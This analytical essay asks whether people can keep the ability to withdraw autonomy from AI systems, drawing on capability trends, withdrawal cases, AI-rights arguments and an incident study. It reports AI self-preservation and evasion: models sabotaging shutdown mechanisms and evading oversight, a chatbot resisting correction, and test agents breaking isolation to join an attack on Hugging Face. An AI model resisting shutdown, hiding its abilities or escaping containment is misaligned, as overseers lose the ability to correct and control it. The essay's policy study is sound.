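The growth rate is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The task lengths are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, a researcher on the original study, writing for METR (2026), still put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, which would mean only a three- or fourfold increase each year.

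Autonomy is a permission, so a tenfold increase in task length does not mean ten times as much autonomy. People can give a lot of autonomy to a system that does short tasks. Renewing a prescription probably takes a physician a few minutes, yet in the last phase of Utah's pilot the software renews most prescriptions without review. A model that could do a week's programming would have no autonomy if a person had to approve each step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can act alone.

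A 50% success rate is also far too low for many services. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need much larger sets of tasks to measure performance at that level. Most of its tasks involve programming and have clear answers. When it tested models on using a computer by sight, the task lengths they could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

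Still, the arithmetic suggests that a drill can go out of date quickly. Staff who took over from last year's system practiced the jobs it did then. If the organization has since installed a model that can do much longer jobs, and has given it some, the old result is little evidence of whether staff could take over now. Organizations should therefore run a new drill before they adopt a much more capable model or widen its permissions, even if the yearly one isn't due.

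### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could become faster still if AI does more of the research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, their best guess was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. METR can see such evidence only when a company gives it access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

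Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much work AI must be doing to produce this effect. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic's progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. For overall progress to double without faster growth in computing power, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

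speed of improvement ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Cotra's estimate is very rough, but it shows how dependent an AI company could become. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, going back to working without it would cut their output by 90%, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved the same speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher surveyed there would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep its best coding agents for three months. The researchers might not make that trade in practice, but their answers suggest that withdrawal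 would be unpopular even among people who know the risks well.

Faster progress also leaves less time to act on a tripwire. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, while Cotra thought it already had. At one doubling every 3.6 months, task lengths will more than double if people take four months to recognize a crossing.

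Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls such a short timeline an outlier even among people who worry about AI catastrophes, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away. If Christiano's fear came true, it would happen before a one-year permission granted today came up for its first renewal.

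### Safeguards that need the AI's cooperation

A more capable AI system could be better at defeating the safeguards that depend on its cooperation, but other safeguards would keep working whatever it did.

| Safeguard | What people need from the AI system |
|---|---|
| Trained staff | Nothing |
| Withdrawal drill | Nothing, if people cut its access from outside |
| Limits on integration | No hidden dependencies added by the system itself |
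| Error limit on a running service | Nothing, if people check the answers |
| Capability threshold | Full effort on tests |
| Sunset clause | Accurate records for the renewal decision |

A trained nurse can give the right dose even if the AI system has misled everyone about its abilities. A capability threshold fails then, because testers can judge a model only by the behavior they observe. Researchers have found that some models can recognize tests and sometimes evade oversight, and Anthropic lists hidden abilities and models' awareness of being tested among the limits of its risk assessment.

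AI companies try to train their models to cooperate. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. Claude may object openly but should not resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and wants to avoid such decisions for now. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct places human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

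Anthropic's warning about irrevocable power doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, because each grant of autonomy is revocable when it is made. A hospital might sign ten contracts for AI systems, each of which it could cancel at the time, and later find that it can't run without them. Even a perfectly corrigible AI, which shuts down as soon as someone asks, would not prevent this, because nobody would dare to ask with no staff to take over.

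Training does not yet guarantee that models accept shutdown. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite clear instructions. The rate of resistance depended on the wording and placement of the instructions, which makes a model's disposition to accept shutdown a weak basis for a safeguard.

The skeptics' best evidence is perhaps *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company never intended. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, and they put less trust in the company's safeguards and training. If limited ability is the main protection, each more capable model weakens it. They also thought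 Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out unintended aims. Their review was short and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it redacted nothing.

### Slower progress in real work

Google DeepMind's experience is a reason to doubt the fastest forecasts. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the October report may be out of date.

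Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first claim better than the second. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs its models for users. But they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%).

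At that modest success rate, OpenAI's agents could therefore manage tasks more than twice as long as they could seven months earlier. These figures are consistent with METR's rate, which would give nearly a fourfold increase over the same period, but they don't confirm it. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to give the agents. The agents' performance on real work probably lags well behind their test results but improves at a similar rate. If so, organizations have somewhat more time but still can't rely on old drills.

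A shortage of computing power could also slow progress later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings make it more likely, though far from inevitable, that AI progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Anthropic roughly doubled its speed without running short of computing power for experiments. This rules out the most pessimistic theories about such a shortage, but one could still appear as AI contributes more labor.

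### Withdrawals that worked

People withdrew important AI systems in 2026. Anthropic removed Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in a little over seven months. Fable 5 was the most capable of these models and was withdrawn the fastest, while OpenAI needed two attempts to retire the much older and weaker GPT-4o. How hard a system was to withdraw seems to have depended more on how attached people were to it, and how much they had built on it, than on how capable it was.

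That counts against the idea that capability alone closes the option. It also supports limits on integration, since people can control how much they build on a system even if they cannot control how good AI becomes. But capability probably matters indirectly, because organizations hand over more work to AI that does it well. All three withdrawals were also mostly substitutions, so they did not test whether people could take the work back.

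### Coordinated pacing

Competition drives much of this process, so one response is coordinated pacing, in which leading AI developers would agree to limit how fast AI becomes more capable, or governments would require them to. No developer would then fall behind by slowing down, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

Pacing would also make the other safeguards more useful. If the doubling time for task length rose from 3.6 months to a year, task length would only double between yearly drills and quadruple over the term of a two-year sunset clause.

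AI developers need a common way to measure their models before they can set a shared limit. According to the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. OpenAI published its own results as a first step, although they help competitors see where it stands. Sam Altman hopes the industry can agree on common limits.

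A cap on perplexity alone would limit AI capability poorly, because perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training made them far more capable. A cap would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Companies' scores are also hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into pieces in different ways.

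Christiano has called for a pause until AI alignment and security have improved substantially, as thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A pause or a common limit would need to cover every leading developer, including those in China, and people would need a way to check that nobody was secretly continuing development.

Even a successful agreement would answer only part of the skeptics' case, because it would delay better models, but hospitals, banks and government offices could keep handing work to the models they already have. A bank that kept more staff than its rivals would still have higher costs. Removing that disadvantage would take rules for each industry, such as the legal requirement Perez proposes for a minimum level of service when an AI system stops.

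### Signs that the window is closing

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence directly, by tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Wages could be a misleading sign. In their simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do every task, so people could be earning more even as they lose the power to reverse course.

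For a single service, repeated drills could provide better evidence. Suppose the invented company keeps the same 60 trained people, gives them the same amount of practice and repeats its drill every year. If they answer 3,000 queries in the first year, 2,400 in the second and 1,800 in the third, neglect can't explain the decline. The work has become harder to take back, perhaps because the remaining queries depend on records and steps that only the AI handles. The same pattern across many well-prepared organizations would be strong evidence that the option is closing. If staff could still answer 3,000 queries after two years in which AI task lengths had grown a hundredfold, the skeptics would have much less reason to think that capability closes the option.

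A separate test could show whether people can still make the decision themselves. One panel would decide whether to renew an AI system's permission using only records that people had checked, while another would use AI advice as usual. If the first panel could no longer estimate what would be lost by withdrawing permission, or tell whether the system was safe, officials would be unable to judge when to withdraw it, even though they still had the authority to do so.

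## The case against making every grant of autonomy revocable

People may not always want to keep the option to withdraw autonomy from an AI system, even when they could. Keeping the option can cost more than it saves, using it can injure people, and whoever holds it can abuse it. Some philosophers and lawyers also argue that if people can take back anything at will, an AI system has no reason to believe their promises.

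### The price of people who wait

Driverless taxis show how expensive a manual fallback can become. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs them in several American cities, and its cars cover more than 4 million miles a week. Suppose regulators made the company keep enough drivers on standby to take over every trip. If a driver covers 500 miles a week, the company would need 8,000 of them. At an assumed $50,000 a year each, they would cost $400 million a year.

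If regulators withdrew the cars' autonomy for one month every 20 years, the company would pay $8 billion in wages for each withdrawal. The drivers would cover about 17 million miles that month, at roughly $470 a mile, compared with a few dollars a mile for an ordinary taxi. They could also have done other, useful work during the 20 years.

The best reply is that this reserve is unnecessary, because other people already drive for a living. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet. Passengers could switch to ordinary taxis, buses or their own cars, so the state didn't need standby drivers to make the suspension bearable.

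That free reserve of drivers would shrink if driverless cars took over most trips. A city might then pay for a small reserve to cover essential trips, such as those of dialysis patients. Enough drivers for 5% of Waymo's miles would cost $20 million a year on the same assumptions. Cities already pay people, such as firefighters, to stand by when the possible loss is severe. Only about 4% of calls to American fire departments are for fires, though crews spend much of their remaining time on medical emergencies.

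Cost is therefore a good reason not to keep full standby staff for services that people can do without, but it is a weak reason to give up the power to stop the cars, since any sensible operator needs a way to pull them over anyway.

### When the AI is safer than people

Withdrawing autonomy from a system that outperforms people can injure the people the withdrawal is supposed to protect. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. It estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance.

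If average human drivers took over from the software for a month, they would have between three and four more serious crashes than the software would. The switch would prevent serious crashes only if the software had become more than about 20 times as dangerous as usual.

A regulator usually has to decide before knowing whether the software is faulty. Let *r* be the rate of serious crashes per million miles if it is. Withdrawal reduces expected crashes if the chance of a fault is greater than

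(0.21 − 0.01) / (*r* − 0.01)

| Driver | Serious crashes in a month | Chance of a fault that justifies withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal software | 0.2 | |
| Average people | 3.6 | |
| Faulty software, *r* = 1 | 17 | 20% |
| Faulty software, *r* = 10 | 171 | 2% |

The comparison comes from Waymo itself, although federal rules require the company to report its crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Three crashes is also a small sample, so the true reduction could be nearer 85% than 95%. Withdrawal would also be less harmful than the comparison suggests, because some passengers would take a bus instead of a car. These doubts probably don't overturn such a large difference.

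Supporters of revocability can answer that a good average record is weak evidence about a failure that has not happened yet. One bad update or one hacker could affect every car in a fleet, whereas human drivers don't all make the same mistake at once. As the table shows, even an unlikely fault justifies withdrawing autonomy if it is severe.

Regulators also have less drastic options than removing every car. In late 2025, after Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, the school district asked the company to keep them off the road while children were traveling to and from school. This limited pause would have preserved most of the safety benefit. Waymo declined and updated its software instead.

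A better safety record is thus a reason to demand strong evidence before withdrawing autonomy, and to try a rollback first, but not to give up the option to withdraw. Few AI systems have a record like Waymo's. An owner who argues that withdrawal would cause deaths should have comparable data to support the claim.

### How a stop becomes a threat

Someone who can stop a service can demand something for leaving it running. The threat can work without being carried out, and the target should be willing to give up anything worth up to the loss that a stop would cause. Dependence on a system increases that loss, so it makes the power to stop the system more useful to a blackmailer, while discouraging officials from using that power for good reasons.

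Governments can use this leverage informally. Two weeks after the June 2026 order against Fable 5, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. A court has ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, so the fear of misuse is reasonable.

Owners and manufacturers may use a power to withdraw autonomy for their own ends. In 2023, Polish security researchers reported that trains built by Newag contained code that disabled them after they had stood in a competitor's repair workshop. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers. An AI company could similarly cut off a customer who was about to leave and call it a safety measure. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer who changes a system for safety must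 really be acting for safety, and not using it as cover for commercial motives.

If a command can revoke a system's autonomy, an impostor who imitates the command convincingly can revoke it too. In August 2023, saboteurs halted about 20 Polish trains by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal, three tones that anyone with cheap radio equipment could imitate. The railway had left the signal open so that any train could receive it quickly. An escalator's stop button involves the same compromise. Anyone can press it, as Perez notes, so someone may press it without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders.

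### Authentication, reasons and review

A digital signature makes a stop order much harder to forge. The official signs the order with a secret key, and the AI system's controller checks the signature with the matching public key. The order should name the system, the action and an expiry time. It should also include a number that has never been used before, so that an attacker can't reuse a recorded order.

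A thief might still steal a key, so a large stop could require more than one key. Suppose three officials each hold a key. Each official has a 90% chance of responding within an hour, and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any particular key.

| Keys required | Officials can stop the system within an hour | A thief can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

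Requiring two keys looks like the best compromise for stopping a whole fleet. A single car or hospital ward needs a faster rule that lets one person on the spot act. The figures assume the thefts are independent, which would be wrong if one deceptive email fooled all three officials.

Authentication proves who gave an order, but a real official can still give a bad one. Perez would require every stop order to state its reasons and the conditions for restarting, which would give a court something to test and make a pretext easier to expose. Perez quotes Anthropic's response to the June order, which argued that the power to block a deployment should belong to a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

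American courts already have a test for how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes away their liberty or property. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest (Alexander and Simon, 2026, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*). This test would favor immediately stopping an agent that is emptying bank accounts and hearing its owner within days, but it would favor a hearing before stopping a popular service with no urgent fault.

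### The drilling halt of 2010

Prompt review can correct a badly justified halt but may not reverse its effects. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling there for six months, stopping work on 33 wells.

Companies that served the rigs sued on June 7, and federal judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium 15 days later. He found that the department had not adequately explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. An edit to the department's safety report had also wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium.

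Drilling did not resume, because companies expected another order. The department issued one on July 12, with a fuller explanation, and lifted it on October 12. But until the end of February 2011, it approved no new permits for the kind of well it had halted. The permit delay extended the halt more than four months beyond the moratorium.

The government estimated that the moratorium temporarily reduced employment around the Gulf by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. At least two rigs left for Egypt and the Republic of the Congo. Oil production in the American part of the Gulf fell by about 15% in 2011 and took until 2016 to recover, although aging wells and the companies' own caution also contributed.

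These costs show that a temporary stop can have lasting effects, though they don't prove that the halt was a mistake, since oil was still pouring into the sea when the department ordered it. In a more extreme case, Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it in December 2024.

A law on stopping AI should therefore set deadlines both for reviewing the original order and for deciding whether the system can restart. Without a restart deadline, an agency that loses in court can still keep the system off by leaving applications unanswered. Judges also need technical help, because in a quick review they could release a dangerous system.

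### Promises that people have a reason to keep

The most ambitious objection concerns future AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and pursue goals their owners don't share. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that an unlimited right to switch such systems off could provoke a conflict. They treat AI systems and people as two players in a game, each of which can attack the other or hold back. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

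| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking earns 1,000 instead of nothing. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have earned 3,000 each if both had held back. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

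People could promise not to shut the AI down while still making it work for them. Suppose the AI then gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to mutual attack, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But this arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

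A bare promise is also hard to believe. Every protection for the AI requires people to give something up, so the AI has reason to expect them to break the promise once keeping it becomes a burden.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. For example, an AI could develop a vaccine in return for computing power. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Both people and the AI therefore have a selfish reason to keep their word. Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack first.

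This argument depends on trade lasting a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and suggest that including it would usually just mean more trades were needed. That is not always true. If there is a chance *e* that trade ends after each round, the expected total is

3 / *e*

which exceeds 5,000 only when *e* is below 0.06%. If trade is likelier than that to end, no number of planned trades makes peace worth more than a successful attack. The payoffs are invented, but the problem is general, because AI systems might stop needing anything people sell.

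Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them faster herself, because her time is worth more spent on legal work. A very capable AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein accept that this argument fails if the AI has no better use for its time, or if the energy needed to keep people alive is worth more to the AI than their work.

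### Critics of the bargain

Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that trade could remain peaceful and still leave people worse off than before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and a powerful AI could make that outcome very bad for people.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares nothing for people will accept terms that leave them better off than before AI only if

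θ < 1 − *m*

Here θ is the fraction of full productivity that the AI could reach without people. *m* is the share of resources people need to keep working or to live as well as they did before AI, whichever is larger. If *m* is 30%, trade can protect people only while the AI would reach less than 70% of its full productivity without them.

Once the AI no longer needs people, they can keep their former standard of living only if they can inflict large enough losses on it. If they need 30% of resources to live as well as before, they must be able to destroy more than 30% of what the AI could produce. An off-switch could be one source of that leverage, so giving it up to make a promise credible might remove the AI's reason to keep its side of the bargain. Mohseni also expects any fixed loss that people can inflict to matter less as AI becomes more productive.

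Guive Assadi's defense of property rights for AI, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, doesn't require AI systems to keep hiring people, as he explains in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems protected by property law would have a reason not to undermine it, because whoever takes people's property today might take the AI systems' property next. That is plausible where everyone fears being next. But European settlers took land from indigenous peoples for centuries while their own property stayed fairly secure, so owners can evidently deny others the protections they keep for themselves.

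*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should have an irrevocable right to own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it runs on. People would have no remedy if they had misjudged the AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies this danger in binding commitments generally. They can support cooperation, but they can also prevent people from correcting a serious mistake, and they make an extortionist's threats more believable.

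Salib and Goldstein take a much more limited position. They would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and they expect people to override AI rights after a disaster. They recommend developing an off-switch, because even one that worked only some of the time would discourage an attack. They also suggest that an AI that broke the rules could lose the right to do certain kinds of business, as a dishonest lawyer can lose a license.

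Treating permissions like professional licenses removes much of the conflict with revocability. An AI system could keep its money and contracts while losing permission to prescribe drugs, just as a doctor who loses a medical license keeps their house. The contracts would need to state what happens if the permission ends, as many commercial contracts already do.

### The AI's own interests

Some future AI systems might also have interests that matter for their own sake. Alexander and Simon consider what the law should do if an AI qualified as a person with a right to continued existence. Their suggested requirements include reasoning, a lasting identity, the ability to keep promises, and perhaps consciousness. They don't think today's language models qualify, and they don't recommend building systems that would.

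They argue that even this right would permit an off-switch that only paused the system. If engineers save an AI's weights and current state, they can restart it later, so the pause takes away its liberty temporarily without ending its existence. Anthropic already promises to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

The proposed procedure resembles quarantine. A trusted monitoring system that is not itself a person would pause a dangerous AI at once. A board of people and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it, and a representative the AI had chosen earlier would speak for it. At regular reviews, the government would have to justify continuing the pause, because a pause that never ends amounts to deletion.

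This promise would be easier to keep than a promise never to interfere, which may make it more believable by Salib and Goldstein's reasoning. But it would offer little to an AI whose goals can't wait. An AI that wants to win this year's election, for example, would gain nothing from being restarted next year. People also couldn't safely restart a system that nobody has learned how to correct.

### Who holds the power

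Imagining a perfectly honest and well-informed judge with the power to withdraw autonomy helps separate these objections. The fear of coercion would disappear, because it concerns who holds the power. The safety objection would disappear too, because the judge would leave a safer system running until there was strong enough evidence of a fault. Real institutions can only approximate such a judge, through authentication, stated reasons, quick review and sensible thresholds.

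The cost objection would remain, because standby staff cost the same whoever gives the order to withdraw autonomy. That cost justifies letting the manual fallback lapse where people can easily manage without the service, but keeping the legal right to withdraw autonomy costs little.

Part of the argument about promises would also remain. Even an honest judge might one day decide to shut an AI system down permanently, and a system that foresaw this could have a reason to resist. That possibility supports limits on deleting AI systems or taking what they have earned, if such systems ever exist, but it gives much less support to letting any of them keep a particular job.

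## Whether the means or the authority to stop AI is usually missing

People favor different safeguards partly because they disagree about what is missing when nobody stops a harmful AI system. Supporters of manual fallbacks, withdrawal drills and limits on integration think organizations usually lack the means to stop the system or to manage without it. Supporters of tripwires and sunset clauses think that the means usually exist, but that nobody has both the authority and the obligation to use them.

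If failures to stop AI usually come from lacking the means, or usually from lacking the authority, governments and companies should start with that problem. Perez tried to find out which is more common in a study of about 1,400 incidents, published in October 2026.

### What stopped the systems that stopped

The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents. For each incident, both answered the same questions about whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything else could have stopped it. Perez wrote the questions, resolved disagreements by rules fixed beforehand, and personally decided many of the hard cases. After excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, the study covers 1,213.

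In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. That figure includes cases where the system was withdrawn only after the harm was over. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into and bruised a small child, then went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop. Many harms end within seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt them.

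Institutions stopped most of the other 241 systems. Companies withdrew 76, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies stopped 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A built-in technical cutoff, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", stopped only 32.

In the best-known agency order, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. It acted before investigators had established the cause, and airlines could not fly the aircraft again until they had made specified corrections. Perez finds this kind of staged reopening missing from AI law.

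Of the 972 incidents without a stop, the study found 340 in which someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make someone else use them. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to invent or build the means. The study found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle.

COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, is a typical case of missing authority, since turning it off would have been technically trivial. Journalists reported in 2016 that its errors affected Black and white defendants unequally. Wisconsin's highest court let judges keep using it, with some warnings, and no other institution had the job of suspending it.

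### The reversal for autonomous systems

In these totals, authority was missing four times as often as technology. The result changes when the incidents are divided by how autonomous the system was. The study counts a system as autonomous if it pursued a goal over several steps with little human supervision, which includes driverless taxis but not automatic emergency braking.

| Type of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
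|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not autonomous | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Autonomous | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Perez reports that autonomous systems lacked the technology needed for a stop in 30 cases and the authority in five. This seems to justify the worry that the means to stop AI are missing. The other figures are calculated from the study's totals and percentages.

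The most common problem with autonomous systems was that people had a way to stop them and didn't use it. This happened in 47 of the 82 incidents in which an autonomous system kept running, and in 103 of the 162 involving systems that assist a person's decision. Missing authority was the main problem only for the least autonomous software.

The count of unused stops is probably somewhat too high. When a company can switch off its own system but has no legal duty to, one reader might call that an unused stop and another might call it missing authority. The two models gave different answers on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents, and the study counted the stop as available when no other rule settled the matter. A tripwire would help in either case because it would oblige the company to act.

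People can also fail to use a stop because they misunderstand the danger. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure in the equipment. Operators attributed the alarms to a familiar, harmless problem, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. A tripwire that depends on someone interpreting an alarm can fail the same way.

The 30 cases of missing technology also support fallbacks and drills less than they first appear to. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots, six involved software agents and one involved another kind of system. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had failed to distinguish from a bright sky. The car had brakes but lacked a way to detect the danger in time, which trained staff and yearly drills would not have provided.

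The study also did not record whether services continued after a stop, so it can't show how often organizations kept a system running because they could not manage without it. That may be why some of the stops went unused.

Autonomous systems were stopped more often than others, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for the least autonomous software. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions watch them more closely or because they are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept adding the same political topic to unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is good evidence of a system scheming to stay in operation.

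### How much weight the numbers can bear

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, their agreement on feasibility is 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. There is no such score for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed changing.

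The result for autonomous systems has further weaknesses. The breakdown by autonomy was not planned in advance, the models often rated the same system's autonomy differently, and 35 incidents is a small sample. Still, the split was 30 to five, so a few errors would not reverse it.

The overall result is more fragile because it depends heavily on one labeling rule. The study counts fake images, videos and other AI-generated material spread through online platforms as cases of missing authority, because the law does not oblige anyone to take such material down. These cases could also reasonably be counted as missing technology, since no technology can reliably screen out the material beforehand. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases labeled as missing authority. Counting those 249 as missing technology instead would leave 257 cases of missing authority and 375 of missing technology.

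Most of those incidents also have little to do with withdrawing autonomy. Someone who uses AI to make a fake video has not given the AI permission to act alone, and no fallback or sunset clause would prevent the harm. The 120 incidents with autonomous systems are much more relevant than the other 1,093 to whether people can take autonomy back.

The database also contains only incidents that became public. If an operator notices an error and quietly switches a system off, journalists will probably never hear of it. In many of the recorded incidents, nobody attempted a withdrawal. The 80% figure is therefore not the chance that an attempted withdrawal fails, and it should not be used to estimate *q* in the earlier formula.

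### Six places to halt an agent

Software agents account for only six of the technical gaps, but they may be the hardest systems to stop completely. An agent's model often runs on one company's computers, while the program that carries out its requests runs on another's. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt a running agent.

| Where to halt it | Who usually controls it | What may go wrong |
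|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions already sent are still carried out |
| Connections to tools and services | Organization using the agent | The program tries another tool or route |
| The server running the program | That organization or its cloud provider | Someone or something restarts the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The program continues with requests already made |
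| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Current export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Records are lost, and finished actions stand |

Suppose a hospital's agent starts ordering the wrong drugs. If the developer stops the model, suppliers will still fill the orders already placed. If the hospital blocks the ordering system, the agent might send orders by email. If the cloud provider shuts down the hospital's server, a backup service might restart the agent on another server. The hospital would have to halt the agent in several places and then cancel the orders one by one.

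The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that the people who know about an attack may not control the AI agents behind it. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, found a way to communicate through a shared store of software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face blocked it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which controlled the agents, took another four days to trace the attack to them. Cutting off their access to the shared store would have been another way to disrupt them.

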